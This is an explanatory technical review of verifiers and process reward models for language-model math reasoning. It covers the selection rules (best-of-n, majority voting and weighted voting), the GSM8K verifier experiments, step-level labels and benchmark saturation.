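# How Outcome Verifiers and Process Reward Models Scale in Mathematical Reasoning

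## What verifiers do and how their scaling is measured

In research on mathematical reasoning, a verifier is a model trained to judge whether a solution is correct. The language model that writes the candidate solutions is called the generator, or in some papers the policy or the solver. A verifier can pick the best of many solutions to one problem, or its scores can serve as a reward for training the generator. Since 2021, researchers have measured how much a verifier helps as parts of this system grow, such as the training data, the number of candidate solutions or the models. Their results do not all agree, and several of the best known come from generators far weaker than current ones.

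### Why sample many solutions

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Five attempts at the same problem can therefore give five different solutions and two or three different answers. On a hard problem, the right answer may appear in only one attempt out of twenty. A hundred attempts will then almost certainly include it, but the user still has to identify it among the wrong answers.

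The number of solutions sampled for one problem is the sample budget, n. If each sample solves a given problem with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n samples is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p = 0.05, that chance is 5% for one sample, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred. Its average over a set of problems is called coverage, or pass@n, which is the share of problems for which at least one of the n samples is correct. The chance has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. If a generator always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, its coverage stays at 50% however many samples it draws, but putting the average p of 0.5 into the formula would wrongly predict nearly 100% for many samples.

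Coverage limits every selection method, since no rule can pick a correct answer that was never sampled. How close a method comes to that limit depends on whether judging a solution is easier than producing one. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, discuss this as "asymmetry of verification", meaning that some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check, and others are the reverse. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes seconds. Most competition problems are harder to check. A long counting argument has no quick test of its result, so the verifier has to judge the argument itself.

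### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM), or outcome verifier, learns only from whether each solution reached the right final answer. To train one, researchers sample many solutions to problems with known answers, mark each solution 1 or 0 by comparing its final answer with the reference, and train the model to predict the mark. Labeling takes almost no effort once the reference answers exist, but a solution in which two mistakes cancel out is wrongly marked 1.

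An ORM typically reads the complete solution and returns one number for it, although its training label depends only on the final answer. It can therefore learn to react to a bad step in the middle, even though the label doesn't show where that step is. Surveys often describe ORMs as judging only the final answer, which is accurate for the label but can mislead readers about the model.

A process reward model (PRM) learns from step labels, marks that say whether each individual step is correct. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

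$$r_t=\sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where x is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to and including step t, $f_\theta$ is the trained network, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual training objective is binary cross-entropy: with a label $y_t$ of 1 or 0, the loss is

$$-y_t\log r_t-(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)$$

A wrong step that gets a score of 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.92, and one that gets 0.1 incurs a loss of 0.11, so training pushes the scores of wrong steps down. The hard part is obtaining the labels. People can write them, as they did for the set of 800,000 step labels that later became a standard resource, but the work is slow and takes some mathematical skill. Much later work uses automatic estimates instead of human labels.

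A PRM scores each step, but selecting among solutions requires one score per solution. Two common ways to combine the step scores are to take their product or their minimum. For a three-step solution with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.513 and the minimum is 0.6. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of error. The product also penalises length. Ten steps at 0.93 each multiply to 0.484, so the product ranks that solution below the three-step one, while the minimum ranks it well above (0.93 against 0.6). *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) lists summing as another common choice. A plain sum favours longer solutions because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Two papers can therefore report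 different accuracies for identical PRMs because they combined the step scores differently.

### Three rules for choosing an answer

Suppose that sample i ends in the answer $a_i$ and that the verifier gives it the score $v_i$. Best-of-n returns the answer of the single highest-scoring sample:

$$\hat a = a_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i v_i$$

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses no verifier. It returns the answer that occurs most often:

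$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[a_i=a]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. Weighted voting lets each sample's vote count in proportion to its score:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,\mathbf 1[a_i=a]$$

Suppose five samples give the answers 14, 12, 12, 12 and 14, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Best-of-n returns 14, the answer of the sample with the highest score. Majority voting returns 12, by three votes to two. Weighted voting also returns 12, because the scores for 12 add up to 1.5 and those for 14 add up to 1.2. If the last sample had scored 0.7 instead of 0.3, the total for 14 would have been 1.6 and weighted voting would have returned 14. If the correct answer is 14, only best-of-n got it right. If it is 15, the problem is outside coverage, and no selection rule could have returned the correct answer because none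 of the samples contains it.

What happens to each rule as n grows is a question that Nguyen and colleagues treat mathematically. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a sample gives answer k, with answer 1 the correct one. When the correct answer is the most likely of all, majority voting succeeds with probability at least

$$1-\sum_{k\ge 2} e^{-n(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

If the correct answer has probability 0.5 and two wrong answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, majority voting over a hundred samples succeeds at least 92% of the time, and this lower bound approaches 100% as the number of samples n rises. If some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the probability of success falls to zero as n rises. Ignoring ties, majority voting's accuracy on a whole benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the generator's most common answer is right, even though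 coverage may keep rising.

Weighted voting can avoid this failure. In the same analysis, its result depends on $p_k\mu_k$, the frequency of an answer multiplied by the average score $\mu_k$ of the samples that give it. Suppose the correct answer appears in 30% of samples and one wrong answer in 40%, with the rest scattered among other answers. Majority voting will settle on the wrong answer. But if the verifier gives the correct samples an average score of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.5, the products are 0.24 and 0.20, and weighted voting settles on the correct answer. The verifier does not have to be very good, as long as the difference in scores is large enough to offset the wrong answer's higher frequency.

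For best-of-n, Nguyen and colleagues assume that the scores for each answer follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the answer whose scores have the widest spread wins in the long run, whatever the averages. Scores that pass through a sigmoid cannot exceed 1, so a normal distribution only approximates them and the theorem does not strictly apply. But best-of-n does depend on extreme scores, so a single badly overrated solution can make it choose a wrong answer, whereas in weighted voting that solution is only one vote among many.

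### The benchmarks and their present state

Most of the experiments use a few sets of problems with short final answers that a program can check. GSM8K has roughly 8,500 grade-school word problems that need a few steps of arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues released it in 2021 with the study that first trained verifiers on them. MATH has 12,500 high-school competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects. Many later papers use MATH-500, a subset of 500 of its test problems, because it takes less compute to run. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder contest that the Mathematical Association of America holds each year. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes the 2025 edition as two exams of 15 problems each, with every answer an integer from 0 to 999.

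All of these benchmarks now have little room left to test the strongest models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They computed each benchmark's headroom as 100% minus the average score, weighting more capable models more heavily.

| Benchmark | Headroom left (points) | Models reporting a score |
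|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.4 | 10 |
| MATH | 25.4 | 11 |
| MATH-500 | 7.5 | 14 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.6 | 33 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.2 | 61 |
| AIME 2026 | 5.7 | 6 |

These are averages over whichever models reported a result, so they understate how far the best models have come. This is clearest for MATH, where the headroom is more than three times that of its own 500-problem subset, probably because the two averages cover different models. Only ten of the 117 reports still gave a GSM8K score, as the right-hand column shows. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which follows frontier scores from 2020 to 2025, counts a benchmark as saturated above 90%, and even the average GSM8K score in Zhu and colleagues' sample exceeds that threshold.

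In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, where the original paper's best result had been 6.9%. They rate the benchmark's saturation "very high" and note evidence of contamination (test problems leaking into training data). Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical error of the scores. It deliberately treats the test set as having about 22 problems, the square root of 500, which inflates the error. The rating does not depend on that choice, because with all 500 problems counted, the standard error of the gap is about 0.7 points, and a one-point difference still falls within the usual 95% margin.

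The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives AIME 2026 scores of 97.7% for the Beam model, 97.1% for Inkling and 99.2% for GLM 5.2. Each of the thirty problems is 3.3 points, so all three models are less than one problem short of full marks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by a group at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that runs the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that the competition benchmarks MathArena started with were saturated within a year, and that most of the remaining room for improvement is in research-level problems. The strongest model it tested, GPT-5.5, scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs, and 74% on research-level questions.

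A verifier can improve on single-sample accuracy only on problems where a single sample can be wrong. If a generator is right 98% of the time, a verifier can add at most two points, which is too little to compare verifiers on a few hundred problems. The published curves on GSM8K and MATH are still good evidence about the generators that produced them, but repeating the experiments with a frontier model requires harder problems. If those problems ask for proofs, there is no final answer to compare, so even ORM labels, which are usually easy to produce, become hard to produce.

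### What can be scaled

Five quantities recur in the experiments:

- the number of training problems from which the verifier learns;
- the labels, which can grow in number or become finer, from one mark per solution to one per step;
- the number of samples per problem, n;
- the size of the generator, usually in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network);
- the size of the verifier, in the same unit.

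Saying that one method "scales better" than another means little without specifying which quantity is being increased. Adding training problems may steadily improve a verifier, while adding samples per problem may stop helping after a few dozen. Researchers also often build the generator and the verifier from the same base model, and when both grow together, an improvement in final accuracy could come from either.

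Measuring how a verifier scales also requires specifying what stays fixed, including the method it is compared with. A survey by V and colleagues cites a finding by Setlur and colleagues that the gap between verifier-based and verifier-free scaling widens as the allotted compute increases. The survey defines "verifier-free" methods as those that train a smaller model to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces, so the finding does not settle how a trained verifier compares with majority voting. The measure of benefit also has to be specified, because two valid measures can show opposite trends. If a verifier raises a weak generator's accuracy from 50% to 60% and a strong one's from 90% to 95%, the strong generator gains half as many percentage points, but the verifier removes half of its errors, compared with a fifth of the weak generator's.

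Many plots put n, the number of samples, on the horizontal axis, which leaves out the compute used to score each sample. When the verifier is as large as the generator, reading a solution once takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing it did, so weighted voting over 32 samples uses about as much compute as majority voting over 64. Some newer verifiers, which Zheng and colleagues class as generative, write a critique before they give a score. If such a verifier is also that large and its critique is as long as the solution, the compute per sample roughly triples, and 32 scored samples should be compared with a majority vote over 96. A verifier much smaller than the generator adds almost no compute, so a comparison at equal n is close to fair. The verifier also needs labels and training, and whether to count these depends on how many problems the finished system will answer.

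## Trained verifiers against further fine-tuning on grade-school problems

Researchers can use a few thousand solved problems to improve a language model's answers in two ways. They can fine-tune the model to imitate the written solutions, or they can train a verifier. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-3 family with up to 175 billion parameters. In its best-known result, a 6-billion-parameter (6B) generator with a 6B verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model. Its accuracies are now outdated, since reported scores on GSM8K, the study's benchmark, average above 90%, but later verifier experiments started from its method.

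### Fine-tuning alone

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K to compare trained verifiers with further fine-tuning. Contractors wrote the problems and solved them in ordinary language, in two to eight steps, and the team split them into about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Other contractors then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any with differing answers. A second check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of the problems, so differences between scores above about 98% mean little.

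GPT-3 models often got plain arithmetic wrong. The training solutions therefore mark each calculation, and when a model writes a marked expression such as 4*2 at test time, a calculator program fills in the result. Both the fine-tuned models and the generators paired with verifiers used this calculator, so it gave neither method an advantage. Bugs in the calculator's first version lowered most of the reported scores by less than one point.

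For the fine-tuning baseline, each model trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training set) and then gave one answer per test problem at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token. A fine-tuned 6B model solved 20.6% of the problems, but only 5.2% when trained to give the final answer without intermediate steps. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists a score of 35% for the fine-tuned 175B model.

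Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Cobbe and colleagues extended this trend, "naively" in their own description, to estimate what an 80% score would require. The two scores above are enough to reproduce the estimate approximately. The slope between them is

$$\frac{35-20.6}{\log_{10}(175/6)}\approx 9.8$$

percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The remaining 45 points would then need about 4.6 further tenfold increases, or roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ parameters. The study's own estimate was 10¹⁶, about 57,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3. Accuracy did not follow a straight line as the training set grew, which made that direction harder to extrapolate, but Cobbe and colleagues thought that the 175B model would need at least 100 times as many training problems.

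The estimate for model size did not hold for better-trained models. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the same training set. The version with 7 billion parameters reached 35.9%, about the same as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters. They found that a model's pre-training loss, its error at predicting text during its initial training, predicted its accuracy better than its parameter count did. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) passed 80% with a 1.3B generator and a 1.3B verifier after fine-tuning on 12.3 million synthetic problems, over 1,600 times the size of the GSM8K training set.

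### Training and using a verifier

The verification method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the generator on the training problems for 2 epochs.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.7 and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Train the verifier on these labelled solutions for 1 epoch.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

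The last step is best-of-n with n = 100. With 7,500 training problems, the second step produces about 750,000 labelled solutions.

A test problem from Cobbe and colleagues shows why choosing among many attempts can help. A kennel has three German Shepherds that each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs that each eat 3 kilograms, so the dogs need (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147 kilograms a week. The fine-tuned 175B model answered 56 because it counted only one dog of each breed, and the fine-tuned 6B model answered 49. With verification, both model sizes returned 147. A model that writes one solution token by token has no separate way to repair early mistakes like these.

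In one published example, a solution reached the right number by faulty reasoning, and the verifier gave it a low score. In another, the verifier gave a high score to a solution that subtracted 400 from the price of the wrong piece of jewellery. Cobbe and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often either result occurs.

The verifier is a language model with one special token reserved for scoring. The score is the model's output for that token, scaled and shifted by two learned numbers. By default, the verifier starts as a copy of the fine-tuned generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the generator's way of writing makes the generator's solutions easier to judge.

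### Why the generator trains for only two epochs

The baseline trained for 20 epochs and the generator for only 2, because the best model for a single guess is a poor source of candidates for a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6B model for 100 epochs and tracked test@1, its accuracy with one guess, and test@100, its coverage with 100 samples. Test@1 rose almost throughout, while test@100 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

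They attribute this to overconfidence. Fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which for a training solution with probability p is −log p, so the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. After many passes over the same solutions, the model concentrates its probability on a few continuations, even on new problems. When its most likely solution is wrong, most of a hundred samples contain the same mistake.

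*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) compares two models on a pair of problems. The first always solves one problem and never the other, so its coverage stays at 50% however many samples it draws. The second solves each problem with probability 0.1, so it scores only 10% with one guess but reaches more than 99.99% coverage with 100 samples.

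They also measured the effect on Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, which they fine-tuned on MATH to give answers without any reasoning:

| Epochs of fine-tuning | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | About 4,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Over the four epochs, single-guess accuracy rose by 3 points while coverage with 256 samples fell by more than 20 points. A 70B model from the same family did the same. Easy training problems hurt performance most. Near the end of the first epoch, more training on MATH's easiest problems already worsened performance with 256 samples.

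The decline was much milder when the model learned from written-out reasoning, as GPT-3 did on GSM8K. Its coverage with 64 samples rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five, a drop small enough that it might be measurement error. Stopping after exactly two epochs therefore probably matters less than stopping well before dozens of epochs.

Chen and colleagues also tried a loss that rewards coverage directly,

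$$-\log\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$$

where N is the number of samples that the finished system will draw. Once p is well above 1/N, the solution is likely to appear somewhere among the N samples and the training signal for it almost vanishes. With N = 64 and written-out reasoning, coverage with 64 samples after five epochs was 64.3%, against 60.9% with ordinary cross-entropy. Single-guess accuracy was lower, at 7.8% against 9.9%. These numbers assume a perfect checker, so they show what a verifier has to choose from and not how well a trained one would choose.

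### Accuracy as the training set grows

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the comparison between fine-tuning and verification with training sets of different sizes, using 6B and 175B models. Verification did not help when there were few training problems, but it overtook fine-tuning when there were enough. The 175B models needed fewer problems to reach that point than the 6B models.

They suggest that the slow start occurs because a verifier can memorise answers. With 500 training problems, the verifier sees 50,000 sampled solutions, but it can label them all correctly by remembering 500 numbers, without learning anything about reasoning. Those numbers don't help it judge solutions to a new problem. As the number of problems grows, memorising the answers becomes harder and general signs of a sound solution become more useful. The study did not test this explanation separately. The generator also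 learns from the same problems, so a larger training set can improve the candidate solutions as well as the verifier.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) isolated the verifier's contribution more clearly in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* by leaving the generator's parameters unchanged and giving it a few worked examples in the prompt. When the verifier's scores were used to weight a vote, cutting its training set from 1,000 GSM8K problems to 250 reduced accuracy by only about 2 points. Best-of-n with the same solutions did considerably worse than majority voting. A verifier trained on a few hundred problems can therefore help weight a vote even if it is too unreliable to choose the answer by itself.

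On the full training set, the 6B model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175B model. The 175B model with a 175B verifier reached 55%, compared with the 35% that Wang and colleagues list for fine-tuning alone. OpenAI described this as "nearly twice the accuracy" of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, though 55% is about 1.6 times 35%. OpenAI also reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test drawn from the same problems.

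The paper's abstract presents "strong empirical evidence" that verification benefits more from additional data than fine-tuning does. OpenAI's announcement makes the same claim only "if we extrapolate based on current results", which is more accurate because the measurements end at 7,500 problems.

Later theory supports the claim under certain conditions. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare methods that imitate expert solutions with methods that learn from correctness labels on the model's own attempts. In the worst case, for a model that may write H tokens and trains on n expert solutions or labelled attempts, imitation falls short of the best achievable reward by at least an amount proportional to H/√n, while a simple label-based method falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. If n grows in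 proportion to H, the lower bound on imitation's shortfall grows as √H while the upper bound for the label-based method stays constant, so the gap widens.

The reward in this theory depends on speed as well as correctness, since the model earns one point for every token left in its budget after reaching the solution. The result also requires the original model's attempts at a problem to vary widely in reward, with a reasonable chance that an attempt scores somewhat above the model's own average. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the models they examined. In their mathematical experiments with 3B and 8B Llama models, the gap widened as they increased test compute and training data together. The 2021 fine-tuning baseline counts as imitation because GPT-3 learned from human-written solutions. But reinforcement learning with correctness labels counts as a label-based method, so the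 theory supports using the labels and does not rule out training the generator further.

### Scoring every token

Cobbe and colleagues tried solution-level verifiers, which make one prediction after the final token, and token-level verifiers, which make a prediction after every token. They used token-level verifiers by default. These are still outcome verifiers, because every token in a solution has the same training target, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

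Training on one label for every token gives the intermediate scores a definite meaning. The loss was the squared difference between prediction and label. Suppose that 100 sampled solutions begin with the same words and that 30 of them end in the right answer. A prediction v at that point has a total loss of

$$30(1-v)^2+70v^2$$

which is smallest at v = 0.3. An ideal token-level verifier therefore predicts the chance that the generator will finish correctly from that point, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a value function. In the published examples, the score often starts out uncertain and rises as a correct solution progresses, or falls after a clear mistake.

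Predicting the outcome from a partial solution is harder than judging a complete one, and the token-level verifier learned more slowly at first. But it ended up more accurate, and it was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the extra predictions push the verifier to judge the reasoning throughout the solution. Memorising answers helps little with this, because the verifier makes most of its predictions before the final answer appears.

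The verifier also kept training on the generator's original task of predicting the next token of a human-written solution. This task made up half of its training data, which meant repeating the original solutions 100 times to match the number of sampled ones. Adding this language-modelling objective improved accuracy in every comparison in the study, probably because learning how correct solutions read helps the verifier tell good samples from bad ones. This much repetition would severely reduce a generator's coverage, but it does less harm here because the verifier doesn't have to write solutions.

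Dropout also protected against memorising. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step, 20% in these experiments, so that the model cannot depend on any single internal connection. OpenAI had pretrained GPT-3 without dropout, so the team first continued pretraining with it. In the 6B experiments, dropout clearly improved fine-tuning and solution-level verifiers, making these verifiers roughly as accurate as token-level verifiers without dropout. Token-level verifiers gained only slightly, as expected if they already overfit less. The token-level experiment used 300 samples per problem and larger training batches, so its accuracies are not directly comparable with the main results.

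### Model size, number of samples and voting

In the main comparison, the generator and the verifier were always the same size, so it doesn't show which one caused the improvement at 175B. A separate experiment varied their sizes independently. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues infer that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than check the solution thoroughly.

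That inference is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. A larger generator produces more correct solutions, which would raise accuracy even if the system picked one at random. A larger verifier can help only by choosing better from the same set. The generator could have the larger effect even if the verifier checked solutions carefully. Later studies tested more combinations of generator and verifier sizes.

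With 6B models, accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem up to about 400, then began to fall. Adding samples cannot remove a correct solution, so the verifier must have been choosing wrong solutions on problems where a correct one was available. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the drop to "adversarial solutions", which are wrong but get high scores from the verifier.

Such solutions can cause trouble even when they are rare. If one sample in a thousand is a wrong solution that outscores every correct one, the chance of drawing at least one such solution is about 10% with 100 samples and 96% with 3,200. Additional samples also yield correct solutions to fewer and fewer new problems, because the easier problems already have one among the first hundred samples. The 6B verifiers had trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so a search through thousands was more likely to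 turn up kinds of mistakes absent from their training data.

Taking a majority vote among several high-scoring solutions reduced the problem, because a single wrong solution that the verifier overrated could no longer decide the result. The verifier ranks all n solutions, and only the top k count in the vote. Setting k = 1 gives best-of-n, and k = n gives plain majority voting. The best k was between 3 and 5 for 100 samples and about 30 for 3,200. This is only 1% to 5% of the samples, so the verifier's ranking was useful and a vote among all the samples would have been worse.

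### How well the thirty-fold claim holds up

Cobbe and colleagues say verification helps about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. That figure is roughly the ratio of the two model sizes they compared, 175 billion and 6 billion parameters. It comes from one comparison on one benchmark with the full training set, so there is no reason to expect the same factor for other models or problems. With a small training set, verification gave no benefit.

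The 6B system needs less memory and training compute than the 175B model but uses more compute per question. Having a 6B generator write 100 solutions and a 6B verifier read them takes about as much compute as one solution from a 1,200B model, or nearly seven times as much as one from the 175B model. With the same compute, the 175B model could have written six or seven solutions and taken a vote. In training, the 6B verifier processed about 1.5 million solutions, including the repeated human-written ones, against 150,000 for the 20-epoch baseline. Each solution took about a thirtieth of the compute it would have taken at 175B, so training the verifier took roughly a third as much compute in total, not counting sampling.

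A less familiar weakness is that the main comparison did not use dropout. In the study's 6B experiments, dropout improved fine-tuning significantly but token-level verification only slightly. If the same was true at 175B, a fine-tuned model of that size with dropout might well have beaten the 6B verifier, whose lead was small. Cobbe and colleagues did not report that experiment.

The small lead is also statistically uncertain. With 1,000 test problems and accuracies around 35%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging three training runs, as the study did for both systems, does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. OpenAI published the 6B and 175B models' solutions to every test question with each method, so others can compare the systems more precisely, problem by problem.

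The 175B verification result comes from a single run. This weakens the finding that the 175B verifier needs fewer training problems before it starts to help, because that finding depends on the exact shape of one curve. Ordinary variation between runs is too small to explain the gain of about 20 points, and the 30-fold claim is unaffected because it does not involve the 175B system.

A more serious objection is that the fine-tuned model was scored on one solution per problem while the verifier chose from 100, with no majority-voting baseline to show how much of the gain came from sampling alone. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that sampling can account for much of it. Their fine-tuned LLaMA-7B scored 35.9% with one greedy solution and 48.7% with a majority vote over 100 samples, a gain of almost 13 points without a verifier.

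Yuan and colleagues also tested a stronger form of fine-tuning, which uses labelled samples much as the verifier does. They drew 100 solutions per training problem, kept the correct ones that used different sequences of equations, and also fine-tuned the model on those. LLaMA-7B rose to 41.7% with one guess and 52.7% with voting. When they pooled correct solutions from several models, it reached 49.3% with one guess, slightly more than the ordinary fine-tuned model achieved with 100 votes. The method did not help LLaMA-33B when the samples came only from that model, which solved most of the training problems but produced only about 2.8 distinct solutions per problem, compared with 5.3 for the 7B model. The 2021 baseline was therefore well short of what fine-tuning could achieve with the same training problems.

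Li and colleagues supplied the missing comparison with majority voting. They drew 100 solutions per problem from three OpenAI models, using five different prompts, and trained a verifier on 1,000 problems. Their GSM8K results were:

| Generator | One greedy solution | Majority voting | Best-of-n | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (175B) | 8.7% | 21.3% | 27.0% | 30.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 37.1% | 61.3% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
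| code-davinci-002 | 55.3% | 80.0% | 65.9% | 82.3% |

For the GPT-3 model, best-of-n scored about 18 points higher than a single greedy solution, but majority voting alone produced more than two thirds of that gain. The verifier still added almost 6 points over majority voting, so the 2021 study's conclusion that verifiers help GPT-3 holds, although its comparison with a single solution makes their contribution look larger than it is. With code-davinci-002, the strongest of the three generators, best-of-n scored 14 points lower than majority voting, and the verifier helped only when its scores were used to weight the votes.

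These generators learned from examples in a prompt, without fine-tuning on GSM8K, and the verifier was a DeBERTa model far smaller than GPT-3. A verifier as large as the generator and trained on all 7,500 problems, like the one from 2021, might have done better with code-davinci-002. The table therefore resolves the objection only for a system similar to the original. A study of step labels on the same problems soon made the same comparison with a fine-tuned generator.

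Majority voting also beat the 2021 record without any training on the task. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per problem and reached 74.4% with Google's PaLM-540B and 78.0% with code-davinci-002, compared with 55% for the 175B verifier. Both models were much stronger generators than GPT-3. With the older code-davinci-001, majority voting reached only 23.4%, less than fine-tuning alone had achieved with GPT-3.

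## A small set of step labels on the same problems

The 2021 verifiers learned from one label per solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether labels on individual steps would work better, also on GSM8K. They trained an ORM and a PRM for the same 70-billion-parameter generator, and the two verifiers' final-answer accuracies differed by less than a point. This result is limited evidence about the value of step labels, because the PRM had seen very few of them and had started as a copy of the ORM.

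### Two kinds of error

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 7,118 training problems with their written solutions and stopped after just over two epochs, when its loss on held-out problems began to rise. For each of the 1,319 test problems, they sampled 96 solutions and chose an answer by majority or weighted voting. Weighted voting gave an error rate about 1 point lower than best-of-n.

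Final-answer error is the share of test problems answered incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose returned solution contains at least one wrong step. For example, one model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12. The answer is right, but the solution would confuse a student. Someone has to read the steps to find trace errors, because comparing answers with a reference finds only final-answer errors.

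Human raters therefore estimated trace error from 200 correctly answered problems per method, with two ratings for each solution. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so two careless raters would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. The team published five randomly chosen trace errors and considered one of them a correct solution that a rater had rejected because of a blank line.

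### How the step labels were made

Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution from the generator, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

Because their budget was limited, Uesato and colleagues had annotators label the steps of three solutions per problem, choosing problems on which the generator's majority vote was wrong. They accepted 21 of 91 candidate annotators after a qualification test, and later discarded the work of four who often disagreed with the others. This left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. The ORM needed no annotators, so it could be trained on 96 solutions to every training problem. That is about 683,000 solutions, roughly 440 times as many as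 had step labels.

Because there were so few step labels, the team started the PRM from the ORM's parameters and trained it on those labels at a twentieth of the earlier learning rate.

### Results for the fine-tuned generator

| Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error | Range of trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Weighted voting with the ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
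| Weighted voting with the PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |

The lower end of each range counts only solutions that both raters faulted, and the upper end counts those that either rater faulted. With the ORM, the lower end of trace error fell from 4.8% to 0.6% and the upper end from 18.0% to 8.3%. The ranges in the first two rows overlap, but they are not confidence intervals, so the overlap doesn't mean that the ORM made no difference. The difference between the ORM and the PRM is much less certain. It is about two solutions in 200, and both raters found a mistake in only about one solution for each verifier.

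The table also includes the comparison with majority voting that the 2021 study lacked. A single greedy solution from this generator had a final-answer error of 41.1%. Voting alone reduced that by almost 19 points, and the ORM removed a further 7.5 points, a third of the remaining errors. A verifier as large as its generator could therefore still improve considerably on voting, at least with a generator that got two in five problems wrong.

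### Why an outcome verifier agreed with step labels

As in the 2021 study, the ORM made a prediction after every step, and all the predictions in a solution had the same target. If a five-step solution first goes wrong at step four and ends in a wrong answer, its outcome labels are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, while its step labels are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with both sets of labels on 162 held-out solutions containing 913 steps. The predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels only 77% of the time, even though the ORM had trained on outcome labels.

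Their explanation is that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the one given. Spotting bad steps lets a verifier predict the outcome fairly well, so outcome labels alone may be enough to teach that skill.

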